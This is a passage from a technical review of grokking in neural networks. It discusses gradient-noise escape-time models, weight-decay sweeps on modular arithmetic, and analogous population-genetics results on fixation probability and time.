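Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, proved a similar result for SGD itself. When the learning rate is small, SGD spends almost all its time near the state of lowest "energy", with the learning rate acting as the temperature. The energy depends on the noise as well as the loss, so the favoured state need not have the lowest loss. The time needed to reach these long-run proportions also grows exponentially as the learning rate falls. So although lower temperatures favour the lower penalized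 loss more strongly, they also make a run of practical length less likely to reach it.

### Where the comparison with heat fails

Gradient noise is much stronger in some directions than in others. Huang and Deng describe it as typically strongest where the loss is steepest, which makes sharp minima less stable than wide ones of the same depth. Because of this unevenness, no single temperature describes the network, and its parameters can keep circulating after the loss has levelled off, so the odds formula is only a guide. Some researchers also report rare, very large jumps in the noise. If these occur, the time a network takes to leave a region would depend mainly on the region's width, not its depth, but the evidence for them is contested.

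Noise also fades as the network fits its data, because the gradients of the individual examples all shrink. *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (2021) shows that for squared error the noise is roughly proportional to the loss. The temperature at loss L is then cL, where c is proportional to η/B. Adding up dL/(cL) along the climb gives ln(L_top/L_min)/c, which replaces ΔU/T_eff. Apart from a correction for the number of steep directions, the wait grows as (L_top/L_min)^(1/c). With c = 0.5 and a barrier top at a loss of 0.1, this factor is 100 for a network that starts at a loss of 0.01 and 10,000 for one that starts at 0.001. A network with exactly zero loss would never leave, but Azizian and colleagues' theorem excludes this case because it assumes that noise never vanishes. Networks that grok are usually close to zero loss when the wait begins.

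Adaptive optimizers change how the temperature depends on batch size. In Acharya and Dhakal's analysis of AdamW, a parameter's random motion is proportional to ηΣ/(√Σ + ε)², where Σ is the variance of its gradient noise. When the noise is much larger than ε, this reduces to η, because the optimizer divides the noise by its own size. It also divides the loss gradient by √Σ, which is proportional to 1/√B. The temperature, which is the ratio of the noise to the scaled gradient, is therefore proportional to η/√B, instead of η/B as in SGD. Doubling the batch size lowers it by about 30% instead of 50%.

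### Noise that simplifies the network

Noise can also push a network steadily in one direction. The clearest case is label noise, where training changes some labels at random at every step. The random labels keep the gradients from vanishing, so the parameters keep fluctuating around the solutions that fit the data. Huang and Deng report that this makes the parameters drift slowly toward solutions with lower curvature, and in some simple models toward solutions with few non-zero weights. The effect depends on the model and does not extend to datasets with fixed wrong labels, which a network can memorize.

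Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, found a related effect with correct labels. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, and the neuron outputs zero for zero input, SGD can never change those weights. Close to that state, the noise is proportional to the weights. If each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, the average stays the same, but one step of each kind leaves 0.75 of the weight. A typical weight therefore shrinks toward zero.

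In one dimension, zero attracts the weight if L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0, where D measures the noise and is proportional to η/B. If L″(0) = −1, the loss pushes the weight away from zero, but the noise draws it back once D″(0) exceeds 2. Raising η/B past this point changes the outcome as well as the timing, because SGD cannot undo the collapse to zero. Chen and colleagues found vanished and duplicate neurons in trained deep networks, and showed in a simple linear model that collapse can improve generalization. But a simpler network does not always follow the intended rule, and a high enough η/B can remove neurons that the task needs.

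### Random walks among fitted solutions

An early conjecture about grokking was that SGD first reaches a more or less random point in the set of solutions that fit the training data, and gradient noise then moves the network along this set until it happens to reach a region that generalizes. In this account, weight decay speeds up the search by keeping the network near the origin, where there is less to explore.

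*How to explain grokking* (2024) also predicts that if each new training example rules out a similar fraction of the memorizing solutions, their volume shrinks exponentially as the dataset grows, and so does the time needed to leave them. This agrees with Power and colleagues' observation that grokking takes much longer with less data. However, the circuit-efficiency explanation also predicts that less data favours memorization, so the agreement does not show that noise is responsible.

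Another early conjecture was that noise degrades narrow circuits faster than general ones. Every training example reinforces a general circuit, whereas only one example reinforces a given entry in a lookup table, and updates for the others can damage it. The conjecture had no experimental support when it was proposed. If it is right, the effect should weaken as batches grow, because an update that uses all the data reinforces every entry at once.

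*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) describes a more recent comparison with glass, which stays disordered because its molecules move too slowly to rearrange. On this view, generalizing solutions occupy the larger volume and no barrier blocks the way to them, but the network moves toward them slowly because its gradients are weak once it has fitted the training data.

### Two tests of exponential waiting times

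Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the Arrhenius law most directly. Since T_eff is proportional to η/B, the law predicts that the logarithm of the escape time rises in a straight line with B/η. They used a linear network with three layers and 170 parameters, trained on data with two features of strengths 0.9 and 0.8. If the network has learned a feature of strength a up to strength s, its share of the penalized loss is

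½(s − a)² + (3λ/2) · s^(2/3)

The penalty rises infinitely steeply at s = 0, as in the circuit-efficiency theory when κ is above 2, so a network that has learned only one feature is at a local minimum.

From random starting points, the networks learned both features in about 10 epochs. To trap networks in a one-feature solution, Ersoy and Wiesner first trained them at λ = 0.361, where the weaker feature disappears, and then lowered λ to 0.32. At a learning rate of 0.08, the network kept only one feature for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the second. They also measured escape times at five learning rates η from 0.0005 to 0.005, with 50 random seeds each and a batch size of 64. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of escape time against 1/η had an R² of 0.991 (1 would be perfect). Escape times proportional to 1/η would give about 0.91 over the same five rates, so the result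 favours an exponential law.

This test is weaker evidence for the mechanism. Ersoy and Wiesner never varied the batch size in it, although their prediction depends on B/η. They also predicted that the wait would be longer in deeper networks, but did not test this. Their other prediction was that grokking would proceed in stages, one for each feature. They saw two long waits in a network that they had trapped before it learned either feature, but they did not look for such stages in an ordinary grokking task.

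The barrier heights do not match either. The slope of the line implies a barrier of 0.15, but they put the lowest path over the barrier at 0.003. They attribute the gap to the other 169 directions in parameter space, but in their formula this correction is proportional to temperature, so it would shift the line without making it steeper. Solving their equation for the weaker feature at λ = 0.32 gives a barrier of about 0.028 and a penalized loss of 0.340 with the feature and 0.320 without it. The trapped network, which lacked the feature, therefore already had the lower penalized loss, so loss cannot explain why it left, though a difference in volume could.

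In another experiment, they trained on only 25 examples and reproduced the usual grokking curve, with test error falling after about 1,500 epochs. The batch size was again 64, so unless they sampled with replacement, every batch contained all 25 examples and there was no sampling noise to cause the escape.

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tried an Arrhenius-type law on modular addition. The hypothesis was that the time from memorizing to generalizing depends exponentially on the change in free energy between the two. The free energy comes from singular learning theory, which studies models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. For n examples it is nL + c·log n, where L is the loss and c is a measure of complexity that is smaller when the region of good fit is larger. This free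 energy plays the same role as the loss and volume terms in the odds formula.

Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Among these, the logarithm of the delay fell as the change in free energy rose, but the R² was low. Lakkapragada counts this slope as consistent with the hypothesis, although the formula in the paper implies the opposite sign. Excluding the networks that had not grokked also removed the longest delays. In a second test, on 60 tiny networks that go through several abrupt changes in one run, the direction of the slope depended on the method used to detect the changes, and Lakkapragada calls the result inconclusive. A more basic problem is that the delay in the Arrhenius law depends on the height of the barrier, which cannot be determined from the difference in free energy between the two end states.

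### Noise or drift

Grokking does not need gradient noise, since it also occurred in full-batch training by Nanda and colleagues and by Acharya and Dhakal. When Acharya and Dhakal added random noise of equal strength in all directions to plain SGD, test accuracy rose to about 60–80%, higher than without noise, but the network did not fully generalize within a million steps. The comparison with AdamW changes both the optimizer and the noise, so it does not isolate the effect of noise.

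More noise can even slow learning. In *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), Sahasrabudhe trained small transformers on a task where a first cue leaves several possible answers and a second cue picks out the right one. The networks first ignored the second cue, then suddenly began to use it. Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002, which increases gradient noise, lengthened the wait from 2,100 to 7,550 steps. If the network had to cross a barrier, more noise should have shortened the wait. The network was instead at a saddle point, where noise apparently made a shallow downhill path harder to follow. Most of these results come from a single seed, and waits varied widely where Sahasrabudhe compared seeds.

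*The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) separated the effect of learning rate from that of noise by varying both the learning rate η and the batch size B over 120 runs on a memory task. At a fixed learning rate, doubling the batch size roughly tripled the chance per step that a network would start to solve the task. Neither study's networks had memorized their data before the wait, so the results may not carry over to grokking, though the experimental design would.

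A suitable experiment would start many runs from one memorizing network and use plain SGD, since AdamW's step sizes themselves depend on the noise. The two accounts then make different predictions:

| Change | Drift | Crossing a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Double B, keep η and λ | About the same number of steps | Many more steps, since the factor e^(ΔU/T_eff) is squared |
| Double η and B together | Half as many steps | Half as many steps |
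| Use all the data in every update | About the same number of steps | No switch |
| Repeat with a different order of examples | Similar delays | Delays that vary by about as much as their average |

The last row follows because a network that needs a lucky sequence of gradient errors to escape gets no closer to escaping as time passes, whereas under drift every training run makes steady progress. Truong and colleagues proved their delay law for the average squared norm, so individual runs can vary somewhat, but only a little when noise is low.

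These comparisons concern only the delay. To test whether noise also affects which algorithm the network ends up using, researchers would need a second set of runs with the same settings, started from a generalizing network. If both sets ended with the same mix of algorithms, and that mix changed with η/B, then noise would be affecting the outcome. If each set kept the algorithm it started with, the runs would have been too short to test the odds formula.

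## Fixation under weak selection in population genetics

Population genetics has a precise theory of how a population changes when a variant's small, steady advantage is combined with random change. R. A. Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright laid its foundations in the 1920s and 1930s. The theory separates the chance that a variant takes over a population from the time this takes, and the same change in conditions can affect the two differently.

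### Drift and selection

Suppose each of the N individuals in a population has two copies of a gene, as in most animals, and the 2N copies come in two variants, A and B. In the simplest model, every new generation draws its 2N copies at random from the previous one. Even if A and B are equally good, the number of copies of each changes by chance, which is called *genetic drift*. Without new mutations, drift continues until one variant has disappeared and the other has reached *fixation*.

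*Selection* systematically favors one variant over another, and the selection coefficient s measures how strongly. At s = 0.01, a copy of A leaves on average about 1% more descendants than a copy of B. If A has frequency x, selection raises x by about s·x(1 − x) per generation, while drift changes it by a random amount with variance x(1 − x)/(2N).

In a single generation, drift usually changes a variant's frequency much more than selection does. With N = 1000, s = 0.001 and both variants equally common, selection adds 0.025 percentage points to A's frequency, while drift typically moves it up or down by 1.1 points. But the effect of selection grows in proportion to time, whereas the effect of drift grows only with the square root of time, because random changes partly cancel. In this example, the two effects would be about equal after 2,000 generations.

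### The probability of fixation

Kimura (1962), in *On the probability of fixation of mutant genes in a population*, gave a general formula for the chance that a variant reaches fixation. Let u(p) be this chance when the variant has frequency p. One generation later the frequency is p + δ, where δ is small and partly random. Averaged over all possible values of δ, the chance of fixation must be the same as before, so u(p) equals the average of u(p + δ). Expanding this average for small δ gives

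M·u′(p) + ½V·u″(p) = 0

where M is the mean of δ and V is its variance. This is called the diffusion approximation, because the same mathematics describes particles spreading through a liquid. Here M = s·p(1 − p) and V = p(1 − p)/(2N). The factor p(1 − p) cancels, which leaves u″ = −4Ns·u′. Since a variant with no copies cannot fix and one with all the copies already has, u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, and the solution is

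u(p) = (1 − e^(−4Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

A new mutant starts as a single copy, so p = 1/(2N) and its chance of fixation is

u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

For N = 1000 this gives:

| s | 4Ns | Probability of fixation | Relative to a neutral mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | −4 | 0.000037 | 0.075 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0005 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 4 | 0.0020 | 4.1 |
| 0.01 | 40 | 0.020 | 40 |

A new neutral mutant has a 1/(2N) chance of fixation, because each of the 2N copies is equally likely to be the ancestor of all later ones. In a large population, the chance for a mutant with advantage s approaches 2s, as Haldane found in 1927. About 98% of new mutants with a 1% advantage therefore disappear, mostly early on, when the variant can be lost because its few carriers leave no offspring. If a variant with the same advantage already has 50 of the 2,000 copies, its chance of fixation is 63%, and with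 200 copies it is 98%.

Some papers write the formula with 2Ns in place of 4Ns. *Fluctuation theorems and exact multi-allele fixation probabilities* (Yuzbashyan, Feigel and Morozov, 2026) does so because each of the N individuals in its model has one gene copy, so N is also the number of copies. For real populations, N is the effective size, meaning the size of an idealized population with the same amount of drift.

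The formula also assumes that every copy adds the same advantage. If only individuals with two copies of the mutant benefit, selection has almost no effect while the mutant is rare, because hardly any individuals have two copies. Kimura found that the chance of fixation in this case is about √(2s/(πN)), where s is the advantage of having two copies. With s = 0.02 and N = 1000, this is 0.0036. A mutant that adds 0.01 per copy gives individuals with two copies the same advantage, but its chance of fixation is 0.020.

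The strength of selection, s, may also vary at random, for instance with the weather. This variation affects every copy of a variant at once, so unlike drift, it does not average out in a large population. In one of Kimura's examples, a variant's mean advantage is only a tenth of the variance of s. Starting at a frequency of 1%, the variant has only about a 3% chance of taking over, even in a very large population.

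### The role of Ns

For small s, the chance of fixation relative to a neutral mutant is 4Ns/(1 − e^(−4Ns)), which depends on N and s only through their product. The same advantage can therefore be decisive in one population and almost irrelevant in another:

| N | Ns | Advantageous (s = 0.001), relative to neutral | Harmful (s = −0.001), relative to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
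| 100 | 0.1 | 1.21 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.1 | 0.075 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 40 | about 10⁻¹⁶ |

In a population of 10, the advantageous and the harmful mutant are almost equally likely to become fixed, while in a population of 10,000, selection effectively rules out fixation of the harmful one. Drift takes on the order of N generations to carry a variant through the population, and selection takes on the order of 1/s generations to change its frequency substantially. Ns is the ratio of these two times. If Ns is far below 1, drift fixes or eliminates the variant before selection has much effect.

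The values in the last row are large because a neutral mutant's chance of fixation falls from 0.0005 with 1,000 individuals to 0.00005 with 10,000. A single advantageous mutant's chance is 0.0020 at both population sizes.

*Weak selection* is the case where selection is only a small correction to drift. The formula then becomes approximately

u(p) ≈ p + 2Ns·p(1 − p)

The first term is the neutral probability and the second is the correction. Selection raises the average frequency by s·p(1 − p) in the first generation, so its total effect is 2N times that amount, as Alan Robertson pointed out in 1960. With N = 1000 and s = 0.0001, a new mutant's chance of fixation rises from 0.0005 to about 0.0006.

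With three or more variants the problem is much harder, and it had no exact solution until Yuzbashyan and colleagues published one in 2026. This case matters for bacteria and other asexual organisms, where several advantageous mutations often spread in separate lineages at the same time but only one lineage can take over the population. A common approximation replaces all of a mutant's competitors with a single competitor of average fitness. The exact solution differs substantially from it, so a variant's chance of fixation depends on the particular competitors it faces as well as on their average fitness.

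### How long fixation takes

Most new mutants disappear within a few generations, and the few that fix take much longer. The *unconditional* time is an average over all mutants, so it is a poor measure of how long a takeover lasts. The *conditional* time averages only over mutants that reach fixation. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (Altrock and Traulsen, 2008) calculates both for a model population with one gene copy per individual. In a population of 100, a neutral mutant has an unconditional time of about 10 generations and a conditional time of 198.

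The general theory of conditional fixation times comes from *The Average Number of Generations until Fixation of a Mutant Gene* (Kimura and Ohta, 1969). For a neutral mutant in a population with 2N gene copies, the mean conditional time is about 4N generations. *The length of time required for a selectively neutral mutant* (Kimura, 1970) derives the full distribution. Its standard deviation is 0.538 times the mean, and it has a long tail of slow cases. With N = 1000, the mean is about 4,000 generations and the standard deviation about 2,150.

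If selection is strong, drift matters little once the mutant has become reasonably common. Ignoring drift altogether, the frequency x follows dx/dt = s·x(1 − x). The time to get from one copy to all but one is then

t ≈ (2/s)·ln(2N)

The population size enters only through its logarithm. For N = 1000 and s = 0.01, the estimate is about 1,520 generations, well below the 4,000 for a neutral mutant. This is rough because it ignores drift. The diffusion equation, which includes drift, gives about 850 generations, because mutants that survive the risky early phase have usually spread faster than average, and drift also removes the last copies of the old variant sooner. At s = 0.001 the estimate is far too high, at 15,200 generations compared with about 3,350 from the diffusion equation.

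The conditional time for a harmful mutant with s = −0.001 is also about 3,350 generations. Only about one in 27,000 such mutants reaches fixation, but those that do fix as quickly as the advantageous ones and faster than neutral ones. A harmful mutant can fix only through a lucky, fairly rapid rise, because selection would probably remove it if it rose slowly. The sign of s can thus greatly change a mutant's chance of fixation without changing how long fixation takes.

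### Advantages that depend on frequency

So far, s has been the same however common the variant is. In many situations a type does better or worse as it spreads. Evolutionary game theory describes this with a table of payoffs, which determine how successfully each type reproduces:

| | Meets A | Meets B |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to A | a | b |
| Payoff to B | c | d |

If i of the N individuals are of type A, A's average payoff minus B's is linear in i, Δπ = ui + v. For large N, v is about b − d, the advantage of an A individual among B's. The slope u equals (a − b − c + d)/(N − 1), and it is positive if A's advantage grows as A spreads.

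Altrock and Traulsen studied a process in which, at each step, one randomly chosen individual compares its payoff with that of another. If they are a B and an A, the B switches to A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔπ)), and the reverse switch follows the same rule. The *intensity of selection* β determines how much payoffs matter. At β = 0 every switch is a coin toss and the population changes by drift alone. For small β, the average times for a single A mutant, counted in steps, are

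unconditional: 2N·H + v·N(N − 1 − H)·β

conditional: 2N(N − 1) − u·N(N − 1)(N² + N − 6)·β/18

where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1). Dividing by N converts steps to generations.

The unconditional time depends only on v, which in a large population depends only on b and d. Most mutants disappear while rare, so they encounter almost only B's, and how well A does against other A's hardly affects the average. If b is greater than d, mutants survive longer before they disappear, and more of them start the long process of fixation, so the unconditional time rises.

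The first-order correction to the conditional time depends on all four payoffs, but only through u, so a constant advantage v has no effect on it. This follows from the same symmetry that made advantageous and harmful mutants equally fast. According to *The mechanics of stochastic slowdown in evolutionary games* (Altrock, Traulsen and Galla, 2012), a single A in a population of B's takes on average as long to fix as a single B in a population of A's, for every game of this kind and every strength of selection. If A has a constant advantage v, then B has the advantage −v, so changing the sign of v cannot change the time. A term proportional to v would change sign, so the correction cannot contain one.

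The consequences for the three main kinds of game, in large populations under weak selection, are:

| Game | Unconditional time | Conditional time |
|---|---|---|
| A always does better (a > c, b > d) | Longer than neutral | Shorter if A's advantage grows as A spreads, longer if it shrinks |
| Each type does better when rare (c > a, b > d) | Longer | Longer |
| Each type does better when common (a > c, d > b) | Shorter | Shorter |

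In the last game, selection works against a new mutant, but the mutants that do take over fix faster than neutral ones. They must pass through the range where they are at a disadvantage, and those that stay there long usually disappear. In the first game, a mutant that always does better can take longer to fix than a neutral one.

The expansion holds only for β up to about 1/N, and much stronger selection can reverse the result. For a mutant that always does better, the conditional fixation time eventually falls well below the neutral value as β increases, whatever the sign of u.

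### Stochastic slowdown

Stochastic slowdown occurs when an advantageous mutant takes longer to fix, on average, than a neutral one. *Stochastic slowdown in evolutionary processes* (2010) first described the effect and traced it to an advantage that varies with the mutant's frequency.

Altrock and colleagues explain it with a population of only four individuals. It starts with one mutant, and at each step the number of mutants rises or falls by one. With two or three mutants, both directions are equally likely. With one mutant, the number rises to two with probability q, and otherwise the mutant disappears. An advantage for single mutants means that q is above one half. Their formulas give:

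| q | Probability of fixation | Average steps to fixation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 5 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 6.3 |
| 1 | 100% | 9 |

The advantage makes fixation more likely and, on average, slower. The average time rises because the advantage changes which sequences of events end in fixation, without slowing any particular sequence. A mutant line that falls back to one individual risks extinction. At q = 0.5, half of these setbacks are fatal, so the lines that reach fixation are mostly those that had few setbacks and therefore needed few steps. A higher q lets more lines survive repeated setbacks, and these lines raise the average because they take more steps to reach fixation.

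The effect also appears in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defectors always earn more than cooperators, although everyone would earn more if all cooperated than if all defected. Altrock and colleagues followed a single defector in a population of 20, with payoffs a = 0, b = 5, c = −0.1 and d = 1. The defector's payoff advantage is about 4.1 at the start and shrinks to about 0.4 when only one cooperator is left. With no selection, a takeover takes 380 steps on average. As β rises from zero, the time first increases by up to about 4%, then returns to 380 steps at β of about 0.07 and falls toward 71 steps as β rises further.

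To find the cause, they calculated how long the population spends at each number of defectors. Without selection, successful takeovers spend an average of 20 steps at each number from 1 to 19. Weak selection shortens the time spent with few defectors but lengthens the time spent with many. At first the delay affects more stages than the speed-up, so the total time rises. As selection becomes stronger, the speed-up extends to more stages until it outweighs the delay.

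In one example of a game where each type does better when rare, with 30 individuals, increasing β first lengthened the conditional time, then shortened it to below the neutral value, and finally lengthened it without limit. Strong selection in such a game keeps both types in the population, and only a rare large fluctuation can remove one of them.

Slowdown is mainly an effect of small populations in games where one type always does better. The range of β in which it occurs shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The 4% increase in the example is modest, although other processes show larger increases. By 2012 no one had reported slowdown in real populations, but Altrock and colleagues note that biologists had had little reason to look for it.

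### The long-run distribution over genotypes

After one genotype (a particular version of the gene) fixes, new mutants still arise and occasionally replace it, so over very long periods a population moves from one genotype to another. Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, showed that the share of time a population spends at each genotype has the same mathematical form as the Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probabilities of a physical system's states at a fixed temperature.

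The derivation assumes that mutations are so rare that each one fixes or disappears before the next arises. The population then has a single genotype nearly all the time. It moves from genotype 1 to genotype 2 at a rate equal to the number of new mutants per generation times the chance that each one fixes. If mutation is equally frequent in both directions, the ratio of the forward and backward rates is the ratio of the two fixation probabilities. With Kimura's formula and an advantage s for genotype 2, this ratio is

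u(s)/u(−s) = e^((4N − 2)s)

The long-run odds between the two genotypes are the same. In physical terms, log fitness corresponds to negative energy, and population size to inverse temperature. A small population is "hot" and spends much of its time at less fit genotypes, while a large one is "cold" and stays near the fittest. *A model with Darwinian dynamics on a rugged landscape* (2016) compares a temporary fall in population size to a brief rise in temperature.

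For N = 1000 and s = 0.001, the odds are about 54 to 1 in favour of the better genotype, but they change if inferior genotypes are more numerous. *A universal scaling law determines time reversibility and steady state of substitutions* (Manhart, Haldane and Morozov, 2012) gives a genotype's long-run share as its share without selection multiplied by a power of its fitness. Suppose that for every good genotype there are 1,000 that are 0.001 less fit, and that all are equally common without selection. The odds are then about 18 to 1 against the good genotypes. Doubling the population to 2,000 raises the fitness factor from 54 to about 3,000, which makes the odds 3 to 1 in their favour. Population size can therefore change which kind of genotype prevails, even when every genotype's fitness stays the same.

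Sella and Hirsh describe this balance with a quantity called *free fitness*, by analogy with free energy in physics. It combines the fitness of a group of genotypes with a bonus that increases with the number of genotypes in the group and shrinks as the population grows. In the example, having a thousand times as many genotypes gives a group a bonus equivalent to a fitness difference of 0.0017 when N = 1000, which outweighs its disadvantage of 0.001. When N = 2000, the bonus is only 0.0009, which is too small to outweigh the disadvantage.

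Another consequence is that, in the long run, replacements that improve fitness are as frequent as those that reduce it. This contradicted the nearly neutral theory of molecular evolution, which emphasizes mutations with very small effects on fitness. With odds of 54 to 1, a population at the better genotype is 54 times less likely to change in any given generation than one at the worse genotype, but it spends 54 times as long there, so equal numbers of changes occur in each direction.

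A population can take a very long time to reach its long-run distribution over genotypes. If one copy in a million mutates per generation in each direction, a population of 1,000 takes about 250,000 generations on average to move from the worse genotype to the better one, and about 13 million to move back. Fixation itself takes only about 3,350 generations, and the rest is waiting for a mutant whose descendants take over. The wait is longer still when there are many genotypes separated by inferior ones, and *A model with Darwinian dynamics on a rugged landscape* concludes that populations would then need unrealistic amounts of time to reach the long-run distribution.

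The form of the distribution is fairly robust. In the Moran model, where one individual at a time reproduces and replaces another, a genotype's long-run share is exactly proportional to its fitness raised to the power N − 1 if mutation is equally frequent in both directions. In the model with separate generations, the power law is only approximate, but Manhart and colleagues found that it remains accurate under selection well above what the diffusion approximation allows.

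Wright's distribution describes the frequency of a variant within a single population when mutation continues. Barton and Coe (2009), in *On the application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, point out that it also resembles the Boltzmann distribution, with 2N as the inverse temperature.

### Slower replicators on flatter peaks

If mutations are frequent, a population contains many related mutants at once instead of one genotype at a time, and the fastest replicator does not always win. Biologists often picture fitness as the height of a landscape in which similar genotypes lie close together. Most mutations greatly reduce fitness on a narrow peak, while many do little harm on a flat one.

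*Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) illustrates the effect with two strains in which every mutation is either harmless or lethal. One mutation in ten is harmless in strain A, and one in five in strain B. If half of all offspring carry a mutation, 55% of A's offspring and 60% of B's survive, so B grows about 9% faster if the two replicate at the same speed. If every offspring carries a mutation, 10% of A's and 20% of B's survive, so B grows twice as fast.

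A strain's growth rate is its replication speed multiplied by the surviving fraction of its offspring. If strain A replicates 1.5 times as fast as strain B and half the offspring are mutated, the growth rates are 0.825 for A and 0.60 for B, so A wins. If all the offspring are mutated, the rates are 0.15 for A and 0.20 for B, so B wins. The growth rates are equal when about 91% of offspring carry a mutation. B's win at high mutation rates is known as *survival of the flattest*. The mutation rate changes which strain wins, and waiting longer would not reverse the result.

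Wilke and Adami describe a test with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for resources. Forty strains each evolved for 1,000 generations at both a low and a high mutation rate. The researchers then chose the 12 pairs with the largest differences in replication speed and had the two members of each pair compete. Without mutations, the strain from the low-mutation environment replicated at least 50% faster in every pair, and more than ten times faster in two. It won all 12 contests at low mutation rates and lost all 12 at high ones.

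A population can move to a flatter fitness peak only after a mutant reaches it, and the first mutant there replicates more slowly than the residents. According to theory, this mutant still has a positive chance of fixation whenever the strain it would found has a higher growth rate than the resident strain. That chance depends mainly on how well the mutant's mutated descendants survive, and only slightly on how fast the mutant itself replicates.

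Survival of the flattest and the long-run distribution of Sella and Hirsh can both favour a broad group of less fit genotypes, but for different reasons. In Sella and Hirsh's theory, mutations are rare and the broad group benefits from drift, so its advantage fades as the population grows. Survival of the flattest occurs even in an infinitely large population, where there is no drift, because frequent mutations lower the average growth rate of the strain on the narrow peak.

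The evidence from living organisms was much weaker when Wilke and Adami reviewed it in 2003. RNA viruses were the obvious candidates, since they mutate about once per genome per generation. In one often-cited experiment, a strain of vesicular stomatitis virus took over when it started as a tenth of the population but not as a thousandth. Survival of the flattest could explain this, but so could drift or an advantage that depends on how common the strain is.

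## Experiments that vary the strength of weight decay

The most direct way to test the effect of the weight decay strength λ is to train the same network many times at different constant strengths and record which runs generalize, and when. Three large sweeps of this kind appeared in 2026, all using modular arithmetic and AdamW. Each found a strength below which many or all networks failed to generalize, but these thresholds differ by a factor of about sixty.

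### Three boundaries

Verma trained a four-layer transformer with 0.82 million parameters on half of the table for addition modulo 97, at a learning rate of 0.001. The main sweep has 210 runs at 13 strengths of weight decay (λ), with 10 to 30 random seeds at each. (A seed fixes the starting parameters and the choice of training examples.) Hardly any networks generalized at the weakest settings, while 90 to 100% did between λ = 0.1 and λ = 2. Verma estimates the critical weight decay at 0.0158, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0109 to 0.0200, from a smooth curve fitted to the success rates. Above that value, networks generalized faster as decay got stronger, taking 1,090 epochs at λ = 0.1 and 83 at λ = 2. At λ = 10 the networks collapsed, with all their attention heads (the components that control how a transformer combines its inputs) ending up with identical patterns.

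Truong and colleagues, in their norm-separation paper, used a one-layer transformer on the same task, with the same learning rate and ten seeds at each of eight strengths:

| λ | Runs that generalized | Average step at which they did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
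| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – |

The third sweep covers more settings but has only one seed for most of them. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain networks without attention, on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The 384 configurations combined three widths, four training fractions from 30% to 97%, four learning rates from 0.001 to 0.03, and λ at 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3. Each update used all the training data, and runs lasted up to 150,000 steps. Training diverged in 28 runs, and 297 of the other 356 generalized. Fewer than 60% generalized at λ = 0.1, and nearly all did at λ = 1 or more. Kataria conjectures that the memorizing solution is stable when λ is below about 1, so more training would not lead to generalization. If so, the solution the network ends up with would change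 from memorizing to generalizing at about that strength.

### Predicted and measured delays

The delay formula, t = ln(V_mem/V_post)/(2ηλ), needs only the squared norm when the network has memorized and the squared norm after it has generalized. Truong and colleagues measured both, so we can compare its predictions with the delays in their sweep. All times are in steps, counted from the point at which the network had memorized the training data:

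| λ | V_mem | V_post | Predicted delay | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,648 | 266 | 1,140 | 990 |
| 0.5 | 6,225 | 568 | 2,400 | 2,150 |
| 0.3 | 10,272 | 970 | 3,950 | 4,190 |
| 0.1 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 9,700 | 12,100 |

Every prediction is within about 20% of the measured value. Truong and colleagues leave the factor of 2 out of their law, which would double the predictions, but they derive the law only up to a constant factor.

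The close match is partly luck, because two errors cancel. The norm falls more slowly than it would under weight decay alone, and networks generalize before the norm reaches V_post. In a later paper, *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, the same research group (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects. In one-layer transformers, the squared norm fell at only about a quarter of the rate 2ηλ. In their standard setting, the squared norm started near 11,900, and test accuracy jumped when it reached about 2,500, well above its final value of roughly 500. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, these numbers give a delay of about 3,100 steps, three times as long as in the norm-separation sweep. The two sets of runs differed in the share of data used for training (40% and 50%) and in batch size.

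The measured rate is slow because AdamW rescales gradients, so even small ones produce updates that keep the parameters from shrinking to zero. The norm therefore levels off, and a straight line fitted to its logarithm underestimates how fast it approached that level. The ratio of the measured rate to 2ηλ depends on the architecture, and was 21% for an MLP and 37% and 18% for two kinds of two-layer transformer. Nobody has derived these ratios from AdamW's settings.

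Once calibrated, however, the formula predicts the delay well. Truong and colleagues set the rate and the threshold norm using one combination of settings, then predicted the delay in 26 other runs that differed in η and λ. The longest delay was 41 times the shortest, and the average error was 17.7%, about as large as the variation between repeated runs. With other moduli included, the average error rose to 23.3%, and for modulus 53 it was 67%. This is the strongest evidence so far that, within the range where networks generalize, λ mainly affects how quickly they do so.

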